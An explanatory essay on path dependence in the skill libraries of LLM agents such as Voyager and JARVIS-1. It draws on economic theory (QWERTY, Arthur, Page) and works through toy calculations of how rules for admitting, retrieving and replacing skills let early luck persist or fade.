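# Path dependence in the skill libraries of LLM agents

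## How LLM agents store and reuse skills, and what path dependence means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program built around such a model. It describes a task and the current situation to the model, carries out the action the model writes, and includes the result in the next request. Some agents also save procedures that worked and reuse them on later tasks. A skill is a stored procedure, either code or text instructions, that the agent can reuse. A skill library is the agent's lasting collection of skills.

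Path dependence, a term from economics, means here that an agent's later library and behaviour depend on the order of its earlier tasks, or on how those tasks happened to turn out, as well as on which tasks it met. An agent that stores a clumsy procedure early may keep using it, and may even start to favour tasks that suit it. Or it may later write a better procedure and drop the first. Both are plausible in theory, and which one happens depends a good deal on what the agent stores and how it retrieves it.

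### Why the store sits outside the model

An LLM's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which don't change in ordinary use. What an agent learns during a task exists only as text in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once, and is lost when the agent moves on. *SoK*, a survey of stored skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with a coding agent that has fixed one kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next case as new.

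Further training could put such experience into the weights, but it is slow and expensive, and developers who rent a model over the internet often have no access to the weights. The agent therefore uses an external store, a folder or database of text and code, and copies a few items that look relevant into the prompt (the text it sends to the model). Admission is the decision to save a new item to the store. Retrieval is the selection of stored items to show the model for the current task. It usually works by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

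Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts, $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$: a condition $C$ for when the skill applies, a policy $\pi$ that picks the actions, a rule $T$ for when to stop, and an interface $R$ (name, inputs, outputs) through which other programs can call it. They distinguish skills from tools, which are single fixed operations such as a web search, from plans, which serve one session, and from memories of events, which record what happened rather than how to act. Real systems don't always fit these categories. An experience memory, for example, stores past attempts, plans or lessons and shows them to the model without running them as code. It has no callable interface, but it can influence an agent's actions much as a skill library does.

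Voyager and JARVIS-1, two agents from 2023, fall on opposite sides of that distinction. Both play Minecraft, a video game with no set goal. Players gather materials in a randomly generated world and craft tools that let them collect better materials, progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond.

### Voyager: a library of programs

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presented an agent that plays by writing JavaScript. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the programs, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 handles summaries and general advice. Both models are long out of date, but the loop around them is still a common reference point. Jiang and colleagues used the paper as one of four starting points for their literature search.

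Each pass through the loop begins with the automatic curriculum, which proposes the agent's next task. In Voyager, the curriculum is a GPT-4 call whose prompt includes the agent's state and its completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 returns a short phrase in a fixed format, such as "Smelt 5 raw iron".

Next, the agent retrieves relevant skills. GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on how to do the task. The agent combines this advice with any feedback from the game, turns the result into an embedding, and picks the five skills whose descriptions lie closest to it (fewer while the library is small). Wang and colleagues tested this step on 309 samples and measured a top-five accuracy of 96.5%.

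GPT-4 then writes a program. The prompt contains the code of the retrieved skills and a set of primitives, which are ready-made functions for basic actions like mining a block, crafting an item or smelting ore. It also includes instructions to reuse these programs as much as possible and to write a "generic and reusable" function that checks for the items it needs before using them, since later programs may call it in other circumstances.

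The agent runs the program in the game and collects the program's log messages as feedback, e.g. that it cannot make a stick because it needs two more planks. It also collects error reports from the code interpreter. In one published example, the error arose because GPT-4 had tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft.

A separate GPT-4 call acts as a critic. It receives the task, some background advice on the task and the agent's state after the run, especially its inventory, and judges whether the task succeeded. If the task failed, the critic adds advice. The critic's prompt doesn't include the program, so a wasteful program that ends with the right items passes as readily as an efficient one. The critic can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which it did not accept spider string as proof that the agent had killed a spider.

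After a failure, the agent writes new code using the previous code, the feedback and the critic's advice. It also runs retrieval again, because the feedback has changed the query. The agent gets four rounds per task. If none succeeds, it adds the task to the failed list and the curriculum proposes a different one, though it may propose the failed task again later.

After a success, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program in at most six sentences, leaving out the function's name, and the agent stores the program under the embedding of that description. The published pseudocode has a step that adds a skill but none that deletes one. One of the sample skills has the suffix "V2", which suggests that a second version of a program could enter the library.

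The sample program, `smeltFiveRawIron`, first looks for a furnace in the inventory. If it finds none, it calls `craftFurnace`, which is not among the primitives and so presumably came from the library. It then finds a free spot, places the furnace, and smelts five pieces of raw iron, with coal hardcoded as the fuel. The program never checks that the agent has coal, despite the instruction to check, and the prompt's example of smelting uses oak planks as fuel. Presumably the agent had coal when GPT-4 wrote the program, since a comment in the code mentions "the available coal".

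Three of the five sample skills call functions like `craftFurnace`, and the design is meant to let programs build on one another in this way. Wang and colleagues report that without the library, the agent's rate of discovery tended to level off late in a run.

### JARVIS-1: a memory of plans

*JARVIS-1*, by Zihao Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), a different team from Guanzhi Wang's, describes an agent that works from screen images and uses a mouse and keyboard, as a human player would, instead of writing programs. Its planner combines a language model with a model that matches game images to text. The planner produces a list of short goals, and a separate controller turns each goal into mouse and key actions. The team tried several language models in the planner, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2.

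The memory is a list of key-value pairs. Each key combines a task with what the agent observed when it planned. The value is the plan, which the agent stores only after carrying it out successfully. One task can therefore have several entries, each with its own observation and plan. For example, one plan for making a bed might use wool from nearby sheep, and another might use string from spiders.

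To search the memory, the planner first reasons backwards from the task, up to a depth limit. If the task is to make an enchanting table, it identifies a book, diamonds and obsidian as sub-goals and uses them as text queries. The agent uses the text half of CLIP, a model that gives texts and images comparable embeddings, to compare each query with the task part of every key. It keeps the entries above a similarity threshold and ranks them by how closely their stored images resemble its current view. The agent then adds the best-ranked plans to the planner's prompt as references. It is not quite clear how many it adds, since the main text refers to the top $k$ entries and a figure caption to the single best one for each sub-goal.

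Wang and colleagues write the effect on the new plan as a probability:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the new plan, and $z$ runs over the retrieved entries. The first factor is the weight that retrieval gives to an entry, and the second is the probability that the planner writes plan $y$ given that entry. An old plan therefore affects a new one only by changing the probabilities of what the planner writes.

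Before acting, the planner predicts the inventory after each step of its plan and repairs any step whose requirements the predicted inventory does not meet. If something still goes wrong during play, it tries to explain the failure and plans again. Most of the memory comes from a learning phase in which several copies of the agent play in separate worlds, pick their own tasks from a pool, and write to one shared memory. After four rounds, the memory held 425 successful attempts, and success rates on the key items the team tracked had risen as the memory grew.

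### Running old code and reading old plans

Suppose the agent's next task is to craft an iron pickaxe. In Voyager, GPT-4 can write a new program that calls `smeltFiveRawIron`, which will again use coal as fuel. The prompt requires every skill to take the bot as its only argument, so the new program cannot specify a different fuel, or three ingots instead of five. GPT-4 must either use the old program as it is or write new smelting code. If the pickaxe program succeeds and enters the library, it will still depend on the smelting program, and any later change to the smelting program will also affect it.

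In JARVIS-1, the planner receives an old plan in its prompt, such as one with a step that smelts iron with coal. It may copy the step, replace the coal with planks, or ignore the plan. The check on the predicted inventory can reveal that there is no coal. JARVIS-1 stores the new plan as a separate entry with no link to the old one, so correcting the old plan later would not change the plans based on it.

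In direct reuse, a later solution calls a stored skill or copies it unchanged. In soft reuse, the later solution resembles or adapts a stored skill without calling it. Voyager allows both, because GPT-4 has the retrieved code in its prompt and can call or imitate it. JARVIS-1 can copy or adapt stored skills but cannot call them. An early skill's influence is easier to trace through calls than through imitation. A simple text search can find a call, because the new program contains the old function's name. Imitation has to be inferred from similarity, and two solutions can be similar just because the same model wrote both.

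Some later agents store workflows, which are lists of steps drawn from successful runs with the task-specific details removed. Others store lessons the model wrote about past attempts and add them to later prompts. Anthropic's Agent Skills are folders containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The model opens the file when its short description fits the task. People write many of these files by hand, and in those cases a person chose the early strategy, rather than the agent finding it by chance.

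### Path dependence in economics

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, which comes from the economic historian Paul David. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance events, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. The QWERTY layout grew out of attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and rival designs without the jamming problem were arriving. Then touch typing appeared, and it happened to be taught on QWERTY. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices kept buying those machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining a typist also cost more than refitting a machine. By the mid-1890s the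 industry had locked in to QWERTY.

W. Brian Arthur modeled the idea with people who choose in turn between competing technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, lists four separate consequences: the outcome may be inefficient, market shares become hard to shift, nobody can predict those shares from supply and demand alone, and small historical events are "not always averaged away". The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), describes an economy locked in to a path that is "not necessarily efficient", so a locked-in path can still be a good one.

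By the 2000s the term had spread so far that Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, called it a trendy way of saying that history matters, and offered stricter definitions. Let $h_t$ be the history of a process up to time $t$. If the next outcome depends on the history and the order of events can make a difference, the process is path-dependent:

$$x_{t+1} = G_t(h_t)$$

Page calls a process "phat-dependent" (an anagram of path) if the next outcome depends on the set of past events but not on their order, and writes it as $x_{t+1} = G_t(\{h_t\})$. The usual textbook example of path dependence is of this weaker kind. An urn holds one maroon and one brown ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The shares of the two colours can settle almost anywhere, and chance in the early draws strongly affects where. But three maroon draws and one brown draw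 leave the same balls in the urn whatever their order.

The working definition given at the start covers the effects of both chance and task order on skill libraries, but the two need different experiments. Chance enters an agent's history in several ways. For example, game worlds differ, and Voyager's curriculum deliberately includes a little randomness to vary its proposals. If two runs on the same task list end with different libraries, chance affected the outcome. An order effect is a difference in results when an agent meets the same tasks in a different order. Showing one requires reordering the tasks and repeating each order often enough to rule out chance.

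Page also distinguishes the effect of earlier events on the next outcome from their effect on the long run. If the rule for the urn is to add a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, every draw depends on earlier draws, but the shares always return to half and half. He cites a general theorem that early events don't affect a process's long-run distribution of outcomes if the process has a finite number of states, moves between them by unchanging rules, and can get from any state to any other. A library that only adds skills doesn't meet the last condition, because it can never return to an earlier state, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the effects of early accidents will fade. They may fade anyway, because two libraries can differ in every line of code and still lead to the same behaviour.

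### Order, persistence and harm

The keyboard story contains three claims that people often don't separate. The first is that the order of events changed the outcome, the second is that the early choice persisted, and the third is that this choice was worse than one the industry could have had (David calls it "the wrong system"). Later scholars have contested the third claim, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants suited their users' needs rather well. The first two claims can be true even if these scholars are right.

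The smelting program shows how one of these claims can be true of an agent while another is false. An agent like Voyager might have two tasks, mining coal and smelting iron. If it mines the coal first, it has coal in its inventory when it gets to the iron, so it writes and saves a smelting program that burns coal. If it smelts the iron first, it has no coal yet, so it burns planks, as in the prompt's example, and saves that program instead. Doing the same tasks in a different order produces a different library, which is an order effect. The effect could be short-lived. At the next smelting task, the agent might check its inventory and write new code for whatever fuel it has, and after a few such tasks the two libraries would be hard to tell apart.

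Suppose the first agent keeps using coal. It cooks mutton and smelts gold with coal, and stores new programs that call the old one. Its early strategy has persisted. Puffert notes in the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* that choices made under temporary conditions can outlast those conditions. Here, the temporary condition was that the agent happened to have coal in its inventory. Persistence is not a fault in itself. Coal works, and an agent that reconsidered its fuel every time it used a furnace would waste model calls.

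Whether coal is a worse fuel than planks depends on where the agent is. In a forest, an agent with planks but no coal cannot run the coal program, but could finish immediately with a plank program. In a cave with plenty of coal and no trees, the reverse is true. Coal's longer burn time gives it no advantage in Voyager, because the smelting primitive inserts one piece of fuel for every item. Five ingots therefore require five pieces of coal or five planks, and two logs make eight planks. To find out which program is better, someone has to run both under the same conditions and compare the results.

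Entrenchment is harmful persistence, in which the agent keeps using an early strategy although a better one is available. Its opposite is revision, in which the agent changes, replaces or drops a stored item after new evidence. Jiang and colleagues tabulate what representative systems contribute to each stage of a skill's life, and they rate both Voyager and JARVIS-1 as only partially covering evaluation, the stage that includes revision.

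A strategy can also persist, perhaps harmfully, because of the model's training rather than the order of tasks. For example, GPT-4 might have picked up a preference for coal in training, so that both runs produce a coal program whichever task came first. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to name cobblestone as a fuel, although cobblestone does not burn in Minecraft. In a row of stored programs, that mistake would look just like an entrenched skill. Finding out whether it comes from the library or from the weights requires a no-memory baseline, the same agent run without any stored skills or experiences. If the agent still names cobblestone as a fuel in that run, cleaning the library will not remove the mistake.

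## How the designs let an early skill shape later ones

An agent's library changes a little with each task, and the changed library affects how the next task goes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, put this loop into a formula for a benchmark of agents that learn as they work. In slightly simplified notation:

$$m(t) = U\big(m(t-1),\ z(t),\ \text{chance}\big)$$

Here $m(t)$ is the library after task $t$, $z(t)$ is the record of the agent's actions, observations and feedback during that task, and $U$ is the update rule. In Voyager, $U$ adds a program after a success and does nothing after a failure. Updates can vary by chance because a language model usually does part of the updating and may summarise the same record in different ways.

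The record depends on the library too, because the agent had $m(t-1)$ available while it worked:

$$z(t) = E\big(m(t-1),\ \text{task}(t),\ \text{chance}\big)$$

$E$ stands for execution. A skill stored after task 1 can affect the library after task 2 both by remaining in it and by influencing the record from which the agent draws its next skill.

Lin and colleagues fix the order of the tasks in their benchmark in advance. Voyager's curriculum proposes tasks during the run, but in Wang and colleagues' published pseudocode, the curriculum doesn't receive the skill library. A skill still influences the next proposal indirectly, by affecting which tasks the agent completes and what it is carrying. For the formula to describe Voyager, $m$ would have to include the lists of completed and failed tasks and the state of the game world as well as the skills.

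In the formula, the past affects the future only through $m(t-1)$, so two runs that arrive at the same library, lists and game state face the same odds from then on. Early luck matters only as long as it leaves a trace in what the agent keeps. The formula doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, since an agent that emptied its library after every task would fit it too, and that agent's early tasks would soon have no influence. Although Lin and colleagues call self-evolution "inherently sequential and path dependent", whether a real agent is path-dependent depends on the details of $U$ and $E$.

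### An update rule that ignores order

It is tempting to think that an agent can avoid order effects by using an update rule that ignores order. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, explain why this isn't enough. Their system keeps an estimate of how reliable each skill is. After $S$ successes in $n$ uses, the simplest version of the estimate is

$$\frac{1 + S}{2 + n}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being extreme when there is little evidence. After a single failure the estimate is 1/3, while the raw success rate would be 0, and after a single success it is 2/3 instead of 1. The estimate depends on the numbers of successes and failures but not on their order, so it is phat-dependent in Page's sense. For example, a failure followed by two successes gives the same estimate as two successes followed by a failure.

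But the system also acts on its evidence. For example, once it detects the same kind of failure twice, it adds a warning about that failure to the text the model reads. Suppose an agent must write an output file for each of ten tasks. In two of them, it never produces the file, whatever its instructions, because it lacks the data. In a third, it produces the file only if reminded to. It always completes the other seven.

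If the two hopeless tasks come first, they trigger the warning, the third task succeeds, and the agent finishes with eight successes and an estimate of 9/12. If the third task comes first, it fails because the agent hasn't yet seen two such failures. The warning then appears only after the first hopeless task, and the agent finishes with seven successes and an estimate of 8/12. The order of the tasks changes the outcomes that go into the formula, even though the tasks and the formula are the same.

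In an appendix, Wu and colleagues interpret a small change in accuracy after they reordered their tasks. They write that order doesn't affect the estimate for a fixed set of outcomes. In a closed loop, the outcomes aren't fixed, because early observations lead to actions that change later observations. The same argument applies to Voyager, whose retrieval step doesn't use a skill's age. The argument shows that order effects are possible but not how large they are, which depends on how strongly each part of the loop passes on an early skill's influence.

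### Admission: the first program that works

Voyager uses its four rounds per task to fix errors, and it stores the first program that passes without comparing it with alternatives. The curriculum's instructions then discourage proposing the same task again. If all four rounds fail, Voyager keeps only the task's name and discards the code.

A single success is weak evidence that a method is good. An agent that gets four independent tries with a method that works 30% of the time will succeed at least once in 76% of cases, and a library that admits only successes won't record the failures. (Voyager's four tries aren't independent, since it revises the code each time.) Some later systems also make lasting changes based on little evidence. *SkillCAT* (2026) describes early methods of skill evolution as a loop in which each new attempt edits the current skill once, and lists "single-trace bias"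 among the field's problems. In *SkillDAG* (2026), which stores links between skills, the agent can add a lasting link after a single observation. It can reverse the link later, but the paper leaves open how this kind of learning behaves in the long run.

An agent may also store a failed attempt as a success. Outside benchmarks there is often no answer key, so the agent or a related model grades the attempt before the agent stores it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) notes that reusing cases graded this way reliably improves the agent only if the stored grade reflects the case's true value for later tasks. An inflated grade makes a poor early attempt look like a good precedent.

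Stricter admission seems the obvious remedy. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, object that Voyager checks whether a skill completes its own task, but never whether it makes the agent worse at others. They propose testing each candidate on held-out tasks, which are tasks used only for testing. Let $R(M)$ be the agent's success rate on those tasks with library $M$. A candidate skill $s$ passes if

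$$R(M \cup \{s\}) \geq R(M)$$

An LLM also reviews the candidate and rejects it if, among other things, it contradicts a skill that is already in the library.

A test of this kind can itself create an order effect. Shang and colleagues point out that two skills that are harmless alone can be harmful together, for example because they give conflicting advice. Whichever arrives first passes the test. The other then fails because adding it to a library that contains the first lowers the success rate. The second skill may well be the better one. Shang and colleagues also have a second gate, which starts from an empty set and adds skills one at a time by their measured joint performance. This gate could in principle select a newer skill over an older one, but only if the newer skill has passed the first gate.

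### Retrieval and the prompt

A stored skill has no effect until the agent retrieves it. *MemRL* (2026) splits an agent's behaviour into the same two factors as the JARVIS-1 formula, and notes that earlier systems usually handle the first, retrieval, with a fixed similarity measure. Similarity doesn't directly favour old skills, but it also doesn't reflect how well a skill has worked, so the agent will keep retrieving a skill at the same rate even after that skill has failed ten times.

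Voyager's descriptions make it hard to select skills by quality. The example in the prompt describes a cobblestone-mining program that checks for a wooden pickaxe, crafts one if necessary, explores until it finds a stone block, then mines eight blocks. It doesn't include how long the program took or how reliable it is. Two programs for the same job would get nearly the same description, so a search could not identify the better one. Both might still appear in GPT-4's prompt, which has room for five programs, and GPT-4 could then compare their code.

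Some newer systems let past results affect retrieval, which helps demote bad skills but can also favor old ones. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which older memories dominate because they have accumulated feedback, even when a new memory could be more valuable. The paper proposes a form of Thompson sampling. In the standard version, the agent keeps a range of plausible values for each item's usefulness, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the item with the highest draw. A new item has a wide range because it has little feedback, so it sometimes draws high enough to be picked and tested.

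*SE-GoS* (2026) stores experience in a graph that guides retrieval, leaving the skills themselves unchanged. It strengthens links toward skills the agent actually used. It also marks pairs of skills that the agent used together in failed trials, and removes such a mark only after the pair has repeatedly succeeded. If the marks work as intended, the agent will rarely use a marked pair together, so there will be few chances for the successes needed to remove the mark. One early failure that the pair didn't cause could then stop the agent from using two good skills together for a long time.

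Once an item is in the prompt, its influence depends on how the model treats it. Voyager's prompt lists the retrieved skills after the hand-written primitives and introduces the whole list as "useful programs". The instruction to reuse these programs applies equally to code that the developers wrote and checked and to code that passed once. The form of an item also matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* that agents consistently depend on raw records of past experience but often disregard or misread condensed versions. An early mistake in a stored program or full plan may therefore have more influence than the same mistake in a one-line lesson.

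### Calling an old function

A new skill depends on an old one most directly by calling it. In the invented pseudocode below, which is loosely based on Voyager's smelting program, the last three programs all depend on the first.

```
smelt_three_iron():
    place a furnace
    smelt 3 raw iron, burning coal      # flaw: never checks for coal

make_bucket():
    smelt_three_iron()
    craft a bucket from 3 ingots

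make_iron_pickaxe():
    smelt_three_iron()
    craft sticks from 2 planks
    craft a pickaxe from 3 ingots and 2 sticks

mine_diamond():
    make_iron_pickaxe()
    find a diamond and mine it
```

The agent had coal when it wrote each program, so all four succeeded and entered the library. When it later starts in a world where it has no coal, `smelt_three_iron` fails, and so do the programs for the bucket and the pickaxe. `mine_diamond` also fails, although its own code doesn't mention smelting or fuel, so a model that saw only that code would have trouble finding the cause.

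Now suppose the agent repairs the first program:

```
smelt_three_iron():
    place a furnace
    if carrying at least 3 coal: fuel = coal
    otherwise: collect 3 spare planks; fuel = planks
    smelt 3 raw iron, burning fuel
```

The repair reaches the other three programs through the same calls that spread the flaw, so they work again without the agent editing them. A mistake therefore does the most damage in an early function with many callers, but it is also easiest to fix there.

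A careless repair would also spread to the skills that call the function. Suppose the new version used coal only when there were no planks to burn. Before the repair, an agent with three pieces of coal and four planks could make a pickaxe. Afterwards it would burn three planks and have only one left, too few for the sticks. The more callers a function has, the riskier it is to change, which can discourage an agent or its designers from improving it, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard.

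The repair also has to reach the programs that call the skill. If the agent saves the new version under a new name, those programs will keep calling the old one. In the Voyager sample with the "V2" suffix, the function itself is still named `smeltFiveRawIron`. If the agent runs the newer definition whenever a program calls that name, older programs get the new version automatically.

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) treats the library as a graph of programs that call one another. When a task fails, the system tries to trace the fault to a particular program. It can also reorganise the graph, with a check that undoes the change if necessary. Its "maturity-aware update gating" keeps reliable skills stable and leaves uncertain ones open to change. This protects programs that call a reliable skill from faulty repairs to it. It could also protect an early skill that is reliable but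 inefficient, since a program that takes twice as long as necessary may still succeed every time.

### Copying an old solution

If the agent had copied the smelting code into each program instead of calling it, it would have to find and fix every copy. Skills written as text have the same problem, but the copies are harder to spot because a new text can repeat an old one's reasoning without using its words or its name.

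Shang and colleagues base their argument about "irreversibility" on agents in which a model writes new skills while the old ones are in its context. They call the skills written with a skill $s$ in context the descendants of $s$, and argue that deleting a flawed $s$ leaves behind descendants that still contain the flaw. Cleaning up the descendants too is hard in practice, because existing libraries don't record which skills were in context when the model wrote a new one.

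Deleting the source of a copied mistake clearly isn't enough, but Shang and colleagues also claim that removing $s$ and all its descendants always gives a better result than removing $s$ alone, provided at least one descendant inherited the flaw. Their agents work with the entire accumulated library in context, so the descendants of $s$ include every skill from every later round. Deleting them all would return the library to its state before $s$ was added, removing good skills along with bad ones. Whether that improves the agent depends on how many of the later skills were sound. "Irreversible" here means that deleting the source doesn't undo the damage. An agent that kept its original task records could still rewrite the affected skills from scratch.

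### Storing the result again

The feedback loop is complete when the agent stores a solution that an earlier skill influenced. Suppose the library contains one program that smelts with coal. The agent retrieves it, writes a similar program for gold, and stores that too. Two entries now use coal, so the search for the next smelting task is more likely to find at least one of them. This resembles the urn from Page's paper, except that bad strategies fail more often and failed attempts add nothing to the library.

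Whether this difference is enough to correct early luck depends on the rules for storing and replacing skills. The calculation below illustrates this with made-up numbers, not findings from a real agent.

An agent repeatedly faces the same kind of task and has two strategies: A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and B, which succeeds 90% of the time. When the agent has a stored skill to retrieve, it follows that skill 90% of the time. Otherwise, it picks A or B with equal probability. Without a library, it would succeed 75% of the time.

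**Keep only the first success.** Until something succeeds, the agent picks evenly. On any one attempt, the chance of a success with A is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, and the chance of a success with B is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. The first success is therefore A with probability

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.45} = 0.4$$

An agent that has stored A uses A on 95% of later tasks (the 90% when it follows the skill, plus half of the remaining 10%). Its success rate from then on is

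$$0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 61.5\%$$

An agent that has stored B succeeds at a rate of

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 88.5\%$$

Neither figure changes, because nothing can replace the stored skill. The average over many runs is 77.7%, compared with 75% without a library. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the library helps a little, even though it makes four runs in ten much worse.

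**Store every success and retrieve one at random.** Let $x$ be the share of entries in the library that use A. The agent now tries A with probability $0.9x + 0.05$ and B with probability $0.95 - 0.9x$. Multiplying by the success rates gives the chance that a task adds an A entry, $0.54x + 0.03$, and the chance that it adds a B entry, $0.855 - 0.81x$. So the probability that the next new entry is A is

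$$p(x) = \frac{0.54x + 0.03}{0.885 - 0.27x}$$

The share stops drifting when new entries have the same mix as the library, i.e. when $p(x) = x$. This gives

$$0.27x^2 - 0.345x + 0.03 = 0$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is $x \approx 0.094$. A's share of new entries is smaller than its share of the library when the library is above that value, and larger when it is below, so the expected share settles near 9% from any start. The agent then succeeds about 86% of the time, whichever strategy it stored first.

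It can take a very long time to get there. When the library has $n$ entries, one more entry changes the share by $(p(x) - x)/(n+1)$ on average, so each new entry matters less than the one before. The slope of $p$ at the balance point is about 0.658. A small gap between the actual share and 9.4% therefore shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-(1 - 0.658)} = n^{-0.342}$$

The library has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.342}$, or about 7.6, to halve the gap. Halving it again takes another factor of 7.6, for a total factor of about 58.

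Progress is even slower after a bad start. If the first ten entries all use A, and chance averages out after that, A's share is still nearly 80% when the library has 100 entries and a little over half when it has 1,000. With 1,000 entries, the agent does about as well as it would with no library. The effect of early luck fades in theory, but it might not fade enough to matter for an agent with a few hundred skills.

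**Keep only the latest success.** A third rule shows what replacement does. The library has one place, and every success overwrites what was there. An agent with A stored switches to B when it happens to try B and succeeds, which has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$ per task. An agent with B stored switches to A with probability $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$. The influence of the first entry now shrinks by a factor of $1 - 0.045 - 0.03 = 0.925$ with each task and halves about every nine tasks. In the long run, though, the agent has A stored for

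$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.045} = 40\%$$

of the time. Its average success rate is 77.7%, exactly the same as under the first rule. Early luck has gone, but the agent isn't any better, because it replaces skills without comparing them.

The strategies and the model's tendency to follow what it retrieves are the same under all three rules, so only the rules for admitting and replacing skills determine whether the effect of early luck lasts forever, fades slowly or disappears within a few dozen tasks. An agent can escape the effect of early luck and still not find the better strategy.

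### What works against entrenchment

The toy agent meets one kind of task forever, and its strategies never change. Real agents have several ways out.

Voyager's curriculum prompts GPT-4 to choose a "novel and interesting" next task and to avoid having the agent do the same thing over and over. The curriculum also runs at a temperature of 0.1, while every other component runs at 0 (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random). New tasks may expose the weaknesses of old skills, e.g. when a program that relies on coal has to work in a forest. But the instruction applies only to the choice of task, not the method. An agent that avoids repeating tasks also has fewer occasions to write a second program for the same job, so an early skill can remain the only one for that job.

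Fresh attempts help more directly. Voyager can return to a failed task once its library has changed, and it can always ignore what it retrieves, as the toy agent does on 10% of its tasks. If the toy agent always followed its stored skill, it would never discover B when its library contained only A, under any of the three rules. However, failure usually prompts a fresh attempt, so an agent whose strategy works but wastes time has no reason to look for another.

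Several recent designs include explicit rules for revision. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how useful each skill has been and uses that record to retrieve skills and to decide which to keep or remove. *SkillForge* (2026) treats the library as a population under selection. It retires skills with low fitness and has an LLM rewrite borderline ones, while also training the model that uses the skills. This training changes each skill's fitness, so the system has to keep evaluating skills it has already accepted.

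By default, Wu and colleagues' system retires a skill once it has at least three failures and an estimated success rate below 45%. Strategy A from the toy case succeeds 60% of the time, so its estimate could fall below 45% after a few unlucky tries but would normally stay above it with more evidence. Because the rule uses a fixed standard rather than comparing a skill with the best alternative, it removes bad skills more readily than mediocre ones. A skill like A might still improve, since the system adds a correction after two failures of the same kind.

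The environment can also limit how much early accidents affect later skills. Runs that start very differently must still pass through Minecraft's stages, from wood to diamond, in the same order. Voyager's curriculum also makes runs slightly more alike, because its prompt at first includes only a short list of basic items from the inventory, the agent's equipment and position, and the blocks nearby. The prompt adds the biome after ten completed tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen.

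Within these limits, runs can still differ a good deal by chance. Wang and colleagues want an agent in a desert to learn to harvest sand and cactus before iron, so the starting point is meant to affect the order of the side tasks. Every agent has to smelt iron before it can make an iron pickaxe, but it can use either coal or planks as fuel. Such an environment makes runs more alike in which tools they acquire, and in what order, than in the code they store.

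## Experiments on which task the agent proposes next

Voyager stores programs for tasks that its own curriculum proposed. If those programs also affected later proposals, a chance event early on could lead the agent towards some tasks and away from others. Whether this can happen depends on what information the curriculum receives.

### What Voyager's curriculum prompt contains

Wang and colleagues print the full prompt in an appendix. In it, GPT-4 is a mentor to a player who wants to "discover as many diverse things as possible". Eight rules follow the agent's state and task lists. Under one rule, the agent may repeat a task only if it needs more resources for a harder one. Another rule is a warning that the player may not "have learned enough skills" for a task. GPT-4 has to judge this from the task lists, because the full prompt, like the pseudocode, leaves out the skill library.

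The full inventory enters the prompt only after seven completed tasks. After fifteen, it also includes questions and answers about Minecraft, which GPT-3.5 writes based on the agent's state and progress. In one example from GPT-3.5's instructions, the agent has just crafted a wooden pickaxe, and the suggested question is what it could do after crafting one. The last completed task can therefore influence the next one through these questions as well as the list.

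A stored program can still affect proposals indirectly. Suppose two agents have each completed "Smelt 5 raw iron", one using a program that burns coal and the other using a program that burns planks. Their lists of completed tasks are identical, but the first is short of coal and the second is short of wood, so GPT-4 might propose mining coal to the first and gathering wood to the second. That difference could disappear once both have restocked.

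A failure could have a longer-lasting effect. If the coal program keeps failing in a forest, the smelting task may end up on the failed list. The prompt labels that list "Failed tasks that are too hard" and doesn't say why each task failed, so a task the agent could do with a better program appears too hard. This gives GPT-4 a reason to avoid the task, though it can still propose it again.

Voyager's published item lists give some idea of how far runs diverge. Its three main runs collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, with 105 distinct items across all three. Thirty items appear in every list, including the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes and a full set of iron armour. Fifty-two appear in only one. Many of these reflect the landscape. The run that crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle collected cactus and bamboo, and the one that crossed snowy plains collected a snowball. The runs took place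 in different worlds, so the lists can't show whether the libraries contributed to the differences. They also record what the agent obtained, which is not quite the same as what the curriculum proposed.

### Replacing the curriculum

In one test of the curriculum, Wang and colleagues drew each next task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of items discovered fell by 93%, which would leave about four of the roughly 63 that Voyager normally found in 160 prompting iterations. They suggest that some tasks are too hard when attempted out of order. For example, an agent with an empty inventory has little chance of making a diamond sword, and it stores nothing from the failed attempt.

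They also wrote a fixed list of ten tasks, which starts with mining three logs and ends with mining a diamond. It did worse than the automatic curriculum too, and they point out that a fixed list doesn't depend on the agent's situation. But the comparison is a little unfair, because it measured the number of different items discovered, and the ten tasks name only ten items.

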